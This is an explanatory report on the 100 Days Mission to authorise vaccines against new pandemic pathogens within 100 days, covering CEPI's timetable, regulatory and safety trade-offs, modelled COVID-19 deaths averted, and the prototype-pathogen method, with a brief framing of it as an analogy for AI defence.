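# Preparing for unknown pathogens: the 100-day vaccine goal and its use as a model for AI defence

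## Unknown pathogens, vaccine stockpiles and the 100-day goal

The 100 Days Mission is an international goal to have a vaccine ready for first authorised use within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic pathogen (a virus or other agent that causes disease). The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an organisation in Oslo that funds vaccine development, first stated the goal. In 2021 the G7 governments adopted it and added tests and treatments. Governments can stockpile vaccines against known diseases, but nobody can know the details of a new one in advance. The mission therefore relies mostly on paying for the research, factories and trial networks needed to make the right vaccine quickly once a new disease appears.

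### What a vaccine is and how long one takes

A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless form of a pathogen, or to one distinctive part of it, which immunologists call the antigen. For many COVID-19 vaccines, the antigen is the spike, the protein the virus uses to attach to human cells. The body responds by making antibodies, proteins that bind to the antigen, and immune cells that can persist for years. If the real pathogen arrives later, the immune system responds faster and more strongly. mRNA vaccines, a newer type, contain genetic instructions instead of the antigen, and the recipient's cells use these to make the protein for a short time.

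Developers first test a candidate in animals, looking for toxic effects and signs of an immune response. Phase 1 trials then give it to a few dozen volunteers, mainly to check basic safety. Phase 2 trials, usually with some hundreds of people, help set the dose and show whether the immune response looks promising. Phase 3 is the slow and expensive part. Thousands of volunteers, sometimes tens of thousands, receive either the vaccine or a comparison injection, and the investigators wait until enough of them have caught the disease to show whether disease rates differ between the two groups. The developer then submits the results to a regulator, which decides whether to authorise the product. Meanwhile, engineers must turn the laboratory method into a factory process that gives the same product in every batch.

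Nearly all of these stages traditionally take about a year or more, according to *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), a study by CEPI and the consultancy McKinsey. A typical Phase 3 programme takes 26 to 48 months and the regulator's review about 12. Developers usually finish one stage before paying for the next because many candidates fail, and a factory built before Phase 2 may never be needed. Working in sequence also leaves departments waiting for each other's results or for committees to meet, which CEPI estimates adds about a year to a traditional project. A new vaccine often takes up to 15 years in total, according to the Pandemic Preparedness Partnership's *100 Days Mission to respond to future pandemic threats* (2021), the expert report that put the goal before the G7. Before COVID-19 the record was four years, according to CEPI's *The need for speed*.

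### Why nobody can store a vaccine against an unknown virus

Antibodies that fit one antigen may fit a slightly different one badly or not at all. Even variants of the COVID-19 virus differed in how well they escaped existing immunity. The problem is worse between separate species. A licensed vaccine exists for the Zaire species of ebolavirus, but none existed for its relative Bundibugyo when that virus caused the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record in 2026, with more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths by mid-September. For a virus that no one has yet found in people, there is no known antigen to base a vaccine on, so a health ministry cannot buy one in advance, whatever its budget.

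Treatments are a partial exception. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals already stocked, was the first drug shown in a large trial to reduce COVID-19 deaths. It worked because it damps down the patient's immune reaction, and this effect does not depend on which virus set off the reaction. But no one had bought it for this purpose, and a trial was still needed to show that it worked. The Pandemic Preparedness Partnership dates the result to day 138 of the declared emergency.

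The rest of this report distinguishes three kinds of defence. A **stockpile** is a store of finished products against one named threat. People can use it quickly, but it does not help against other threats. **Response capacity** is the knowledge, people, factories and agreements that can produce a defence once the specific threat is known. It can deal with threats nobody has seen before, but work on a defence cannot start until the threat appears, and the capacity needs funding between emergencies too. A **general barrier** works against a whole class of threats, even when nobody knows which one has come. Masks, distancing and clean indoor air are general barriers against diseases that spread through the air.

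The 100 Days Mission concerns response capacity, but it cannot succeed on that alone, because a vaccine that arrives on day 100 cannot slow the outbreak before then. If cases double every week, one case becomes roughly 20,000 in 100 days. The Pandemic Preparedness Partnership treats distancing, isolation, contact tracing and protective equipment as essential until a vaccine is ready, and CEPI's hope of containing an outbreak depends on such measures and on earlier detection. The mission is therefore not evidence that fast vaccines can replace the other two kinds of defence.

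### From the Ebola epidemic to the G7

The 100-day mission has its origins in the late deployment of an Ebola vaccine. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, at an economic and social cost of over $53 billion. Researchers had been working on a vaccine for more than a decade, but it was not deployed until more than a year into the epidemic, when it proved nearly 100% effective. CEPI's *New vaccines for a safer world* (2025), which gives this account, concludes that much of the epidemic was preventable. That seems fair, though vaccinating people earlier would also have required doses, refrigeration and vaccinators in countries whose health services were already overwhelmed.

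Lack of funding had delayed the vaccine more than scientific difficulty had. Such epidemics are rare and mostly strike people who cannot pay much, and a developer usually needs an outbreak to show that a vaccine prevents the disease. A company is therefore unlikely to recover the cost of the trials. The governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, the medical charity Wellcome and the World Economic Forum launched CEPI at Davos in 2017 to fund work that companies would not. Its early targets were all known diseases, such as Lassa fever, Nipah and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS).

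In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added **Disease X** to its list of priority diseases. The name stands for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. Researchers cannot experiment on an unknown pathogen, but funders can pay for methods that carry over from one virus to the next. The case for response capacity starts with such methods. The WHO moved further in this direction in 2024, when it began to set priorities by viral family, a group of related viruses that share structure and biology.

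COVID-19 closely fitted the description of Disease X. The first vaccine to win approval from a stringent regulator did so 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was faster than any vaccine before it, but by then the world had recorded almost 70 million cases. On day 100, in April 2020, the count was just over 2 million, as CEPI points out in *What will it take?*. That difference is why CEPI, which had just helped to set the speed record, chose a target three times as fast.

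In February 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, built on CEPI's target by challenging the other G7 leaders to shorten the path from discovery to deployment. Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, led the group of experts who wrote the plan, which the leaders welcomed at their summit in Carbis Bay that June. The G20, a wider group of large economies, also supported it before the end of the year, according to the G7 Chief Scientific Advisers' *100 Days Mission First Implementation Report* (2021). The name came from the British government, according to *The 100 Days Mission* (2023) by Gouglas, Christodoulou and Hatchett of CEPI.

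### Who runs it, who pays and who checks

No single body is in charge. CEPI leads on vaccines, other coalitions work on tests and treatments, and national governments control most of the rest, including the regulators. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, a small office whose mandate ends in March 2027, monitors the whole effort. Its steering group includes G7 and G20 governments, the WHO, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the drug industry's international federation, and a CEPI official co-chairs the expert panel that vets its annual report. The people who check the work therefore overlap with those who fund and carry it out. Even so, the Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) calls the target "not yet achievable in many areas" and counts only three vaccine candidates that had moved up a trial phase since the previous edition.

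CEPI depends on pledges, which tend to fall short of what its plans require. At a London summit in March 2022, supporters promised nearly $1.6 billion towards a five-year programme that needed $3.5 billion, Gouglas and colleagues report. CEPI wants $3.6 billion for 2027 to 2031 and had secured $1.1 billion of that when it launched the plan. In September 2026, Norway promised $106 million, the United Kingdom promised up to $134 million, and Ethiopia promised to keep contributing, according to CEPI (2026).

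The wider research effort depends heavily on US government funding. In the 2024 financial year the US government was among the top three funders for every disease that the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat tracks, and the largest for all but three. It was also the main funder of reusable vaccine technologies, the part of the research that matters most for Disease X. In August 2025 a US agency cancelled 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million, although that figure is probably the most the contracts could have paid. Cuts like this threaten response capacity more than stockpiles, because a stockpile that has already been bought lasts until it expires, while laboratory staff who lose their funding move to other jobs.

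### What the goal promises

CEPI's 100-day goal is narrower than the slogan suggests. CEPI aims to have a vaccine "ready for initial authorisation and manufacturing at scale" within 100 days of scientists recognising a pandemic threat, and only "when appropriate".

Initial authorisation means emergency permission to vaccinate the people at highest risk. The regulator would grant it on evidence that the vaccine produces a good immune response, before any trial had shown that vaccinated people fall ill less often. Evidence of protection against illness would come as use spread to other groups. The G7 version of the goal is to have vaccines "ready to be produced at scale", so large production runs may only be starting on day 100. Making enough vaccines for the world and distributing them comes afterwards, and the Center for Global Development, a think tank, has called for a "second 100 days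 mission" to do this.

This distinction matters for the figure CEPI cites most often to show the mission's value. Modellers at Imperial College London, commissioned by CEPI, estimated that a 100-day vaccine would have averted 8.3 million deaths from COVID-19 by the end of 2021. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* presents this estimate as assuming that safe and effective vaccines were available by April 2020. Authorising a vaccine for a few high-risk groups, when factories are just starting production, would save far fewer people unless doses followed quickly. During COVID-19, the poorest countries waited longest for doses.

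The 100-day goal applies only "when appropriate" because emergency development carries more risk than unhurried development, and a mild or slow-moving disease may not justify it. CEPI expects development time to range from 100 days to more than 300, depending on how dangerous the pathogen is and how much researchers already know about its relatives. Early in an outbreak, when no one can yet judge the danger, CEPI would treat 100 days as the default and revise the target as data came in. The proviso is sensible, but it also makes failure harder to establish, since after a missed deadline someone can argue that the outbreak did not call for such speed.

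The 100-day goal has no single agreed starting point. The G7 plan counts from the day the WHO declares an international emergency. CEPI counts from recognition of the pathogen, though it earlier counted from the day scientists sequenced it. For COVID-19, sequencing came 19 days before the emergency declaration, so the vaccine took 326 days from sequencing and 307 from the declaration. That difference is small in a total of 326 days, but it is about a fifth of the time the mission allows.

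People defending against AI threats are in a partly similar position. They can often name the type of threat, such as automated hacking, without knowing which system, method or target it will involve. Should they build finished defences against the attacks they can already describe, keep the capacity to make new ones quickly, or rely on barriers that work regardless of the attack? And how many days, if any, could such a defence take and still be useful?

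## The 100-day timetable, from genetic sequence to first authorised dose

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The British regulator gave the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine emergency authorisation 326 days later. Moderna's vaccine took 342 days, and Novavax's, the slowest of the ten that CEPI studied, took 706. This record led to the 100-day plan. For its 2022 study with McKinsey, CEPI plotted the dates for all ten vaccines and interviewed 46 people, half of them from vaccine developers, about how the work could go faster. Melanie Saville and colleagues at CEPI had raised the same question in the *New England Journal of Medicine* earlier that year.

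### Where the 326 days went

The figures below are days from 11 January 2020, worked out from CEPI's dates. "Stringent" regulators are those whose approval international buyers of medicines use as a guide.

| Vaccine | First volunteer injected | Phase 3 begins | First authorisation in any country | Stringent regulator or WHO listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 103 | 198 | 326 | 326 |
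| Moderna | 65 | 198 | 342 | 342 |
| AstraZeneca | 103 | 138 (combined Phase 2/3) | 354 | 354 |
| Gamaleya (Sputnik V) | 158 | 240 | 213 | 376 |
| Sinopharm | 92 | 186 | 193 | 482 |
| Novavax | 135 | 257 | 660 | 706 |

Making a vaccine to test took much less time than testing it. Moderna had its first batch by day 42. By day 65, it had shown that the vaccine had an effect in the laboratory and in animals and had injected its first volunteer, as the statistician Witold Więcek recounts in Asterisk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine 277 days later, and trials took up most of that time. Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccine took 326 days to reach authorisation, 128 of them after Phase 3 began.

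Researchers in each COVID-19 trial had to wait for roughly 100 to 200 infections before they could be confident that the vaccine worked well. Doubling the number of volunteers should halve the wait, but recruiting tens of thousands of people took months. The alternative is to run trials where the virus is spreading. AstraZeneca did this and had its first results from about 11,000 people in Britain and Brazil, while Pfizer needed more than 40,000 in six countries.

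In the autumn of 2020 the FDA also asked companies not to apply until they had two months of safety data on at least half of their volunteers. Więcek, who advises 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigns for faster kinds of trial, argues that this made early looks at the results largely pointless, since the trials would then probably run until November whatever the early results showed. He leaves out the benefit of the delay, which was two months of follow-up on thousands of people. A 100-day vaccine would not have that sort of evidence at first.

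The companies saved time mainly by running steps in parallel. Pfizer and BioNTech tested several candidates at several doses at once and moved the best into a combined Phase 2/3 trial within 13 weeks. Moderna, which ran its first two phases separately, took 19 weeks. AstraZeneca signed manufacturing agreements in April 2020 and began commercial production that summer, while its Phase 2 studies were still running. This is **at-risk manufacturing**, which means making doses before anyone knows whether the vaccine works and discarding them if it doesn't. Managers also stopped waiting for committees, which CEPI estimates cut the idle time between steps from the usual year to less than three weeks.

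Data processing and regulatory review also sped up. Pfizer had a clean final data set within 22 hours of the last cases, which usually takes three to six weeks. Regulators read results as they came in, known as rolling review, which let the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approve vaccines in 17 to 36 days, according to *Factors, enablers and challenges for COVID-19 vaccine development* (Excler, Saville and colleagues, 2023). According to the same article, this speed required tens of billions of dollars from funders and governments, and regulators put COVID-19 products ahead of everything else, to the detriment of work on other diseases. Excler and colleagues doubt that a less frightening outbreak would prompt the same effort.

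### What best practice alone would save

Suppose a developer matched the fastest performer at every step. CEPI estimates that a vaccine would then take about 250 to 300 days, with a full Phase 3 trial still coming before authorisation. The savings come from several places:

- Laboratory work, animal tests and the first batch take 5 to 7 weeks, down from 9 to 14.
- A single trial of safety and dose takes 13 to 15 weeks, where the existing range was 13 to 19.
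- Phase 3 starts enrolling 2 to 4 weeks sooner after the earlier results arrive.
- Phase 3 itself takes 15 weeks, one week less than the average.
- Filing and review take 3 weeks, down from 5.

The improved steps total 36 to 40 weeks, or 252 to 280 days. CEPI describes this as 15 to 25% faster than the fastest COVID-19 vaccines, although a 300-day timeline would be only 8% faster than Pfizer-BioNTech's. The estimate holds only if developers have already made a vaccine against a related virus, using a technology that adapts quickly, and if trial doses do not run short. The numbers come mostly from interviews and from CEPI's own experts agreeing on what seemed feasible, which CEPI lists as a limitation of the study.

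More importantly, Phase 3 and the review after it take 18 weeks (126 days) even on these favourable figures. A developer who already had a finished vaccine on the day of the alarm would still miss the 100-day target. Working faster cannot close that gap, so the plan has to change the evidence regulators have when they first authorise a vaccine.

### The plan, stage by stage

CEPI's plan has three stages. In roughly the first 30 days, developers adapt a prototype vaccine, one they have already made and tested against a related virus, and produce a first batch for human use. Where a prototype exists for the pathogen itself, the design might take two days. Developers spend the rest of the month manufacturing the vaccine and preparing assays, the laboratory tests that measure immune responses and check each batch. Animal toxicity studies run alongside the first human trial instead of before it.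 The justification is that the **vaccine platform**, the part of the technology that stays the same from one vaccine to the next, has been through such studies before.

About 60 days of human testing follow. Researchers pick one or two dose levels based on earlier work on the prototype and give them to a rapidly growing group of volunteers. If the virus is spreading widely, they can count infections; if not, they measure immune responses. CEPI allows eight weeks for a single-dose vaccine and gives a breakdown for a trial that counts severe cases. Enrolment takes one or two weeks. At least two more weeks pass between the injection and the first infection that counts towards the results, then at least one before symptoms appear and two or more before anyone reaches hospital. Analysis takes about a week. A second dose would add three or four weeks.

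The final 10 days or so are for filing and review. Regulators, who have been reading the data throughout, decide whether to authorise the vaccine for the people at highest risk.

The summary of the same study gives about five weeks, eight weeks and one week for the three stages, a total of 14 weeks, or 98 days. The two versions agree on the total and differ by a few days at each stage, probably mostly because of rounding. The ranges elsewhere in the study matter more. CEPI also gives five to seven weeks for the opening stage and one to two for the filing. If the stages take seven, eight and two weeks, the vaccine arrives on day 119. The 100-day figure therefore assumes the shortest time in each range and leaves no time for a contaminated batch or a trial site that opens late.

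CEPI does not expect every outbreak to allow even this. It sets out three cases, depending on how much earlier work a developer can reuse:

| Time to first authorisation | Can earlier data replace Phase 1 and 2 trials? | Can Phase 3 be a short single-dose trial, or a comparison with animal data? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | Yes | Yes |
| 150–180 days | No | Yes |
| 200–230 days | No | No |

The 100-day goal describes the best case, for which the example is a hypothetical "SARS-CoV-3", a close relative of one of the most studied viruses. A virus from a neglected family would more likely fall into one of the slower cases. A timetable of 200 to 230 days would still save a worthwhile three or four months compared with COVID-19.

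Five things have to be in place before the outbreak for the 100-day case to be possible. CEPI calls them prerequisites:

1. well-studied prototype vaccines for representative viruses in several viral families;
2. trial sites, laboratories and shared procedures that are ready around the world;
3. earlier signs in the blood that a vaccine is producing a protective response;
4. factories that can make and check experimental vaccines quickly;
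5. surveillance good enough to show early on how the pathogen spreads and whom it harms most.

Money and organisation can supply the trial sites, the factories and much of the surveillance. But the whole timetable also depends on finding signs in the blood that show a vaccine protects people, and nobody can schedule those discoveries.

### Authorising a vaccine before anyone has proved that it protects

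Regulators would base the first authorisation on immune responses and safety data from the trial and from earlier vaccines on the same platform. Proof that vaccinated people fall ill less often would usually come later.

The case for starting with the people at highest risk is that they have the most to gain while the vaccine's effects are still uncertain. A nurse on an isolation ward, facing a disease that often kills, would gain much more from a vaccine that will probably work than a healthy student in a city with no cases, though both carry the same risk of a side effect. CEPI would therefore keep early authorisation for "sufficiently grievous situations", such as a pathogen that both spreads easily and kills a large share of those it infects.

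Some governments have already made a version of this trade-off. China authorised Sinopharm's vaccine on day 193, a week after its Phase 3 trial began, and Russia authorised Sputnik V on day 213, almost four weeks before its Phase 3 trial began. Both governments relied on safety and immune data and required Phase 3 trials afterwards. No stringent regulator did the same. CEPI says these early authorisations caused no evident harm. That is somewhat reassuring, but both vaccines turned out to protect people, and two successes are little evidence of how often this approach would succeed.

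Skipping the wait for proof of protection is not enough to produce a vaccine in 100 days. Sinopharm's vaccine took 193 days even though its regulator did not wait. The rest of the saving would have to come from prototypes and from factories that are ready to start.

### How researchers establish an immune marker

An **immune marker** is a measurable immune response, usually an antibody level, that gives early evidence that a vaccine is likely to protect. Specialists call a well-established marker a correlate of protection. Markers save time in the regular updates to the flu vaccine. Manufacturers don't have to recruit tens of thousands of volunteers for each update, because they can measure the immune response in a small number of people and estimate roughly how well the vaccine will protect.

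That knowledge usually comes from trials that counted infections. Researchers take blood from volunteers a few weeks after vaccination and store it. Once enough people have fallen ill, the researchers compare antibody levels in the stored samples between vaccinated people who caught the disease and those who did not. If the risk of illness falls steadily as the level of an antibody rises, that antibody is a candidate marker. Other trials, preferably of other vaccines, then have to show the same pattern.

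Even if people with more antibodies are consistently better protected, the antibodies may not be the cause. People who make many antibodies may also make many of the immune cells that kill infected cells, and those cells could be providing most of the protection. A new vaccine that raised only antibodies would then pass an antibody test but fail in use. This is one reason regulators are slow to accept a marker from one kind of vaccine as evidence about another.

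A new pathogen has no marker because the comparison requires vaccinated people who have been exposed to the virus, and there are none at the start of an outbreak. Developers have three imperfect ways to work around this.

Researchers can use a marker from a related virus, but CEPI acknowledges that they have only a limited ability to apply results from one virus to another in the same family.

In immunobridging, researchers vaccinate animals, expose them to the virus, find the level of immune response at which the animals survive, and then check that human volunteers reach a similar level. This can work only if the disease in the animal resembles the human disease closely enough, and finding a suitable animal may take time.

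Developers can also run a human challenge trial, in which healthy young volunteers receive the vaccine and are then deliberately infected with the virus. Więcek estimates that a trial with 100 to 200 participants could have shown within weeks whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked, and 40,000 people had said they were willing to take part. But preparing a weakened virus that is safe to give may take months, and results in young people are a poor guide to how well a vaccine works in older people, who usually need it most. With a new disease, there may also be no treatment if a volunteer becomes seriously ill. In 2020, regulators showed no real willingness to approve vaccines based on such data, and nobody tested the idea.

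By December 2022 the world had given more than 13 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine, yet Excler and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was still no correlate of protection that regulators widely accepted. As a partial substitute, regulators compared the immune response to a new vaccine with the response to one that had already passed a Phase 3 trial. This helps the second vaccine against a disease much more than the first. For a first vaccine, the nearest equivalent would be a comparison with a licensed vaccine against a close relative of the virus, and most viral families don't have a licensed vaccine.

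The immune system takes 14 to 21 days to respond fully to a vaccine, so a trial that measures the full response has to wait at least that long. CEPI hopes for markers that appear sooner, which could shorten the wait. But an early reading after the first dose of a two-dose vaccine may not predict the final result well.

### What rules agreed in advance can save

Some of the remaining time goes on arrangements that could be made before an outbreak. A trial needs a protocol, the document that sets out who takes part, what the researchers measure and when they stop. Regulators and ethics committees have to approve it, often country by country. If a template has already been agreed, researchers only need to add the details of the new virus and vaccine. Setting up trial networks in advance also saves time. Pfizer could recruit more than 44,000 people at 153 sites because it had a long-standing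 contract with ICON, a company that runs clinical trials. CEPI wants such networks on every continent, doing routine research between emergencies to keep their staff in practice. It also warns that developers may compete for the same sites during an outbreak.

CEPI estimates that better rules and habits at regulators could together save about a month. The basic requirement is a law that permits emergency authorisation. *The Next Public Health Emergency*, by Hoath, Hacker and Skerritt, reports advice from 2025 workshops in Singapore and Cape Town that every country should have such a law before it needs one. The workshops drew more than 110 people from over 30 countries, who also wanted regulators to inspect important factories in advance and to work from one shared application in English. Their boldest proposal was to begin emergency roll-out once Phase 1 trials had confirmed safety, and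 to gather evidence of protection during the roll-out.

During COVID-19, many countries relied on the WHO's Emergency Use Listing, which assesses unlicensed vaccines. COVAX, the international scheme that supplied poorer countries, could not distribute a vaccine without this listing. The WHO listed AstraZeneca's vaccine 47 days after Britain authorised it, and Sinopharm's more than nine months after China did. A vaccine authorised in London or Washington on day 100 might therefore reach countries that rely on the listing much later.

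If a company has already shown that its mRNA vaccines are stable and that the fatty particles carrying the mRNA are safe, platform rules could let a regulator reuse that work when only the genetic instructions change. A 2022 US law created a **platform technology designation** for this. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Its New Platform Technology Designation Program* (2024), the technology must be well understood and reproducible, essential to the product, and adaptable to other products that share common structural elements. The FDA published draft guidance in May 2024 (FDA, 2024), which includes the fatty particles used in mRNA vaccines as an example of a possible platform, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA’s Draft Guidance on Platform Technology Designation*.

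The European Union has only just caught up. It published its new medicines law on 3 December 2026, and most of the provisions will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The reform has two tools that bear on vaccines, which Schmidt (2026), in *New Pharmaceutical Legislation*, explained for the European Commission:

- A **platform marketing authorisation** covers a product with one fixed part and one part that may vary within limits set beforehand, for example to match new variants of a virus.
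- A **platform technology master file** holds the data on a reusable technology, which the EMA checks and certifies once.

The authorisation suits a variant of a known virus. A new pathogen would probably fall outside the limits set in advance, so its vaccine would need its own authorisation. The master file would shorten that review, but it is hard to say by how much. The EMA has certified four such files for animal vaccines since 2022 and has seen fewer questions and quicker assessments, according to its *Webinar on the use of platform approaches* (2026). For human medicines, companies will still have to attach the whole file to each application, which industry representatives at the webinar objected to.

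Platform rules save the most time on manufacturing data and general safety, and at best they could help a developer skip an early trial. Developers still need evidence that the new antigen protects people. In *Preparing for the 100 days mission*, Bennett and Embry (2025) therefore call for a combination of master files, trial protocols approved in advance by regulators, and validated measures of immune response. Governments can legislate for the first two.

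### The safety objection

The obvious worry about a 100-day vaccine is that its recipients will have been followed only briefly. Ordinary vaccines share part of this problem, because their trials are also too small to detect very rare side effects. If none of 3,000 vaccinated volunteers has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. (This is the statistical "rule of three", under which the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n* when there are no events among *n* people.) Pfizer's trial, with some 22,000 people in the vaccine group, could rule out rates above about 1 in 7,000. The unusual blood clots that followed some COVID-19 vaccines and the heart inflammation that followed others were too rare for trials of this size to detect reliably. They were discovered after roll-out, mostly in rich countries, which had given more doses and had better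 systems for detecting side effects.

A Phase 3 trial might also catch other harms that an immune marker would miss. One is vaccine-enhanced disease, in which some vaccines make people who are later infected sicker than they would have been without the injection. It appears only when vaccinated people are exposed to the virus, however good their antibody levels look. A vaccine might also fail to work, and a health worker who trusts it may take risks that she would otherwise have avoided. Więcek thinks it reasonable to assume that more than half of candidates fail at each stage of testing, though a good prototype should improve those odds.

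Early use can also make the missing evidence harder to collect. Once a regulator has authorised a vaccine for nurses, few nurses will agree to join a trial that might give them a placebo. Developers of later COVID-19 vaccines had a related problem because most people had already been vaccinated or infected, which left hardly anyone for a placebo trial like the original ones. If regulators intend to grant early authorisation, they should probably require developers to enrol enough trial volunteers before the first authorised dose.

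CEPI accepts much of this. It says regulators should use the 100-day pathway only once science has removed the most serious of the new risks and the rules have changed to match. Its other conditions are a disease severe enough to justify the remaining risk, a first roll-out under close monitoring, and large trials that continue alongside it until they have measured protection and longer-term safety. It also says the risks must be assessed thoroughly before a pandemic starts. The 2022 study did not include that assessment. CEPI writes that weighing safety against efficacy was not the study's main purpose and still needs to be done for outbreaks of different severity.

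The conditions are reasonable, but they are hardest to meet when speed matters most. In the first weeks of an outbreak, a regulator has to judge whether the disease is deadly enough to meet them, when doctors have mainly seen the sickest patients and the death rate is very uncertain.

### What a day-100 vaccine might have done for COVID-19

But people die while they wait for a vaccine, and at times in 2020 more than 10,000 people a day were dying with COVID-19. The most detailed estimate of how many deaths a faster vaccine would have prevented comes from the Imperial College model behind CEPI's figure of 8.3 million. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024), Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories. The model moves people between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. Excess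 deaths are those above the number expected in a normal year, and are a better guide than official counts where testing was poor. The researchers left out China because its size and unusual epidemic would have dominated the totals.

They then simulated the pandemic again, changing only when vaccination began. The first vaccinations took place on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the sequence appeared, and every country started 232 days earlier than it really had. Each country's roll-out pace and distancing measures stayed the same. In this simulation, the earlier start averted 8.33 million deaths (95% range: 7.70 to 8.68 million), or 57% of the excess deaths up to the end of 2021.

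The well-known figure of $14.35 trillion is the value that economists assign to the years of life saved, and most of it would not have appeared in any budget. In the model, avoided losses of working time come to $1.39 trillion and avoided hospital costs to $63 billion. The method also gives more weight to lives in richer countries. Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of the 8.33 million deaths averted but only $2.87 trillion of the value, while high-income countries account for 1.33 million deaths and $7.77 trillion.

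Barnsley and colleagues also modelled what would have happened without vaccine shortages and with health systems strong enough for every country to vaccinate at least 40% of its people in the first year. They varied the timing of restrictions too, since governments with a vaccine would probably have lifted them sooner. The table gives deaths averted by the end of 2021.

| When countries lift restrictions | Faster vaccine only | Faster vaccine, no shortages, stronger health systems |
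|---|---|---|
| As they did in reality | 8.33 million | 11.01 million |
| Over about six months after most older people are vaccinated, schools first | 7.12 million | 10.30 million |
| Over two months after reaching a vaccination target | 5.76 million | 9.20 million |

If governments lift restrictions quickly, the faster vaccine saves about 2.6 million fewer lives, but the average country spends 70 fewer days under restrictions. Better supply and delivery more than make up for those lives, saving another 2.7 million if restrictions stay as they were and 3.4 million if governments lift them quickly. Governments that plan to reopen early therefore have the most to gain from spending on factories and clinics as well as on faster vaccine development.

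The headline number is probably too high an estimate of what CEPI's plan would achieve. The researchers moved the real roll-out forward to April 2020, which assumes that companies would already have had the stocks and production lines they actually spent most of that year building up. They also assumed that the April vaccines would protect people as well as the real ones did, although nobody would have known on day 100 which candidates worked. One of the researchers sits on CEPI's scientific advisory board, though the team reports that it had full freedom over the design.

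Some effects could have increased or reduced the benefit. Earlier vaccination might have slowed the appearance of new variants or favoured variants that escape the vaccine. People who knew that a vaccine was weeks away might have followed the rules more patiently, or stopped following them. Because the count stops at the end of 2021, the model leaves out most of the benefit to places such as New Zealand, which kept the virus out until later.

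## Prototype pathogens: studying one virus to prepare for its relatives

The 100-day timetable is plausible only where developers have already made and tested a vaccine against a close relative of the new virus. To get that head start, researchers choose a **prototype pathogen**, a virus they study in depth so that they can apply what they learn to the rest of its family. Scientists know of about 120 viruses that cause human disease, and the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID, 2021) judged in its pandemic plan that developing vaccines and drugs separately for each was not feasible.

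Graham and Sullivan, two of the institute's researchers, set out an early version of the idea in *Emerging viral diseases from a vaccinology perspective* (2018). Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Graham and Corbett argued in *Prototype pathogen approach for pandemic preparedness* (2020) that a sustained programme could take vaccines for representative viruses through a first human trial within ten to twenty years, for a "relatively modest" investment. Graham and Corbett had a stake in the method, since both had helped to design a COVID-19 vaccine and had applied for patents on such work.

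### How the method works

Members of a viral family usually enter cells, copy themselves and cause disease in similar ways. Funders first choose which families to study. A family is worth funding if its members could spread widely and few vaccines or drugs exist against them.

Researchers then pick one or more representatives. The most dangerous virus is not always the best choice, because the aim is to learn about its relatives. NIAID considers Zika a threat worth studying for its own sake but a poor model for the rest of its family, which includes dengue and West Nile virus. Practical matters also count, since a virus is easier to work on if laboratories have recent samples of it and an animal that develops a similar disease.

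The next task is to find the antigen. The usual candidate is the protein the virus uses to enter cells, since an antibody bound to that protein can block infection. Researchers isolate antibodies from people or animals that have recovered, work out where each one binds, and test which stop the virus from infecting cells in a dish.

Many of these entry proteins are hard to copy because they change shape when they meet a cell. The protein shifts into a longer, more stable form, which pulls the virus and the cell together. Proteins made in a laboratory often change shape too early, and a vaccine containing them may then raise antibodies against a shape that appears only after the virus has begun to enter the cell. Structural biologists therefore map the protein in near-atomic detail and alter a few of its amino acids to hold it in its pre-infection shape.

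Meanwhile, other teams build the tools for judging a vaccine. Graham and Sullivan wanted antibodies against both the surface and internal proteins of each prototype. These antibodies could serve as standards for early blood tests. Animal models also need to be prepared in advance, ideally using animals that catch the virus by the same route as people and show the same symptoms.

Finally, developers test a candidate vaccine in people. *Prototype Pathogen Approach for Vaccine and Monoclonal Antibody Development* (Cassetti, Pierson and colleagues, 2022) describes NIAID's version, which stops at Phase 2a, a small trial of safety and immune response. Many of these viruses infect too few people for a trial of whether the vaccine protects against infection or disease. When a relative emerges, developers put its antigen into the same kind of vaccine, make the equivalent alteration, and reuse the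 tests and much of the knowledge about dosing. Cassetti and colleagues stress that they are not trying to make a single vaccine that protects against a whole virus family.

### How RSV and MERS research led to a COVID-19 vaccine

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is the best evidence for the method, and the work behind it began with respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which infects nearly all young children and sends many babies to hospital. In the 1960s researchers tested a vaccine made from chemically inactivated RSV, and vaccinated children became sicker than others when they caught the virus. Decades later, structural biologists found that RSV's entry protein changes shape and that the most potent antibodies bind mainly to its pre-infection form. In 2013 a team that included Barney Graham of NIAID published a version of the protein locked in that form. A human trial reported in 2019 supported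 the design.

Coronaviruses belong to a different family from RSV, but their spike protein works much like RSV's F protein. Both are class I fusion proteins. After MERS appeared in 2012, NIAID researchers and their collaborators used it as the prototype for the betacoronaviruses, a branch of the coronavirus family which also includes the virus that caused the 2003 SARS epidemic.

Researchers found that replacing two neighbouring amino acids with proline kept the MERS spike in its pre-infection shape. When the spike changes shape, a bent section near its top straightens into one long helix. Proline is unusually stiff, so placing it at the bend obstructs this change. The same substitution, known as 2P, also stabilised the spikes of the SARS virus and of HKU1, a coronavirus that causes colds. In animals, the stabilised MERS spike produced a stronger immune response than the natural one, at lower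 doses.

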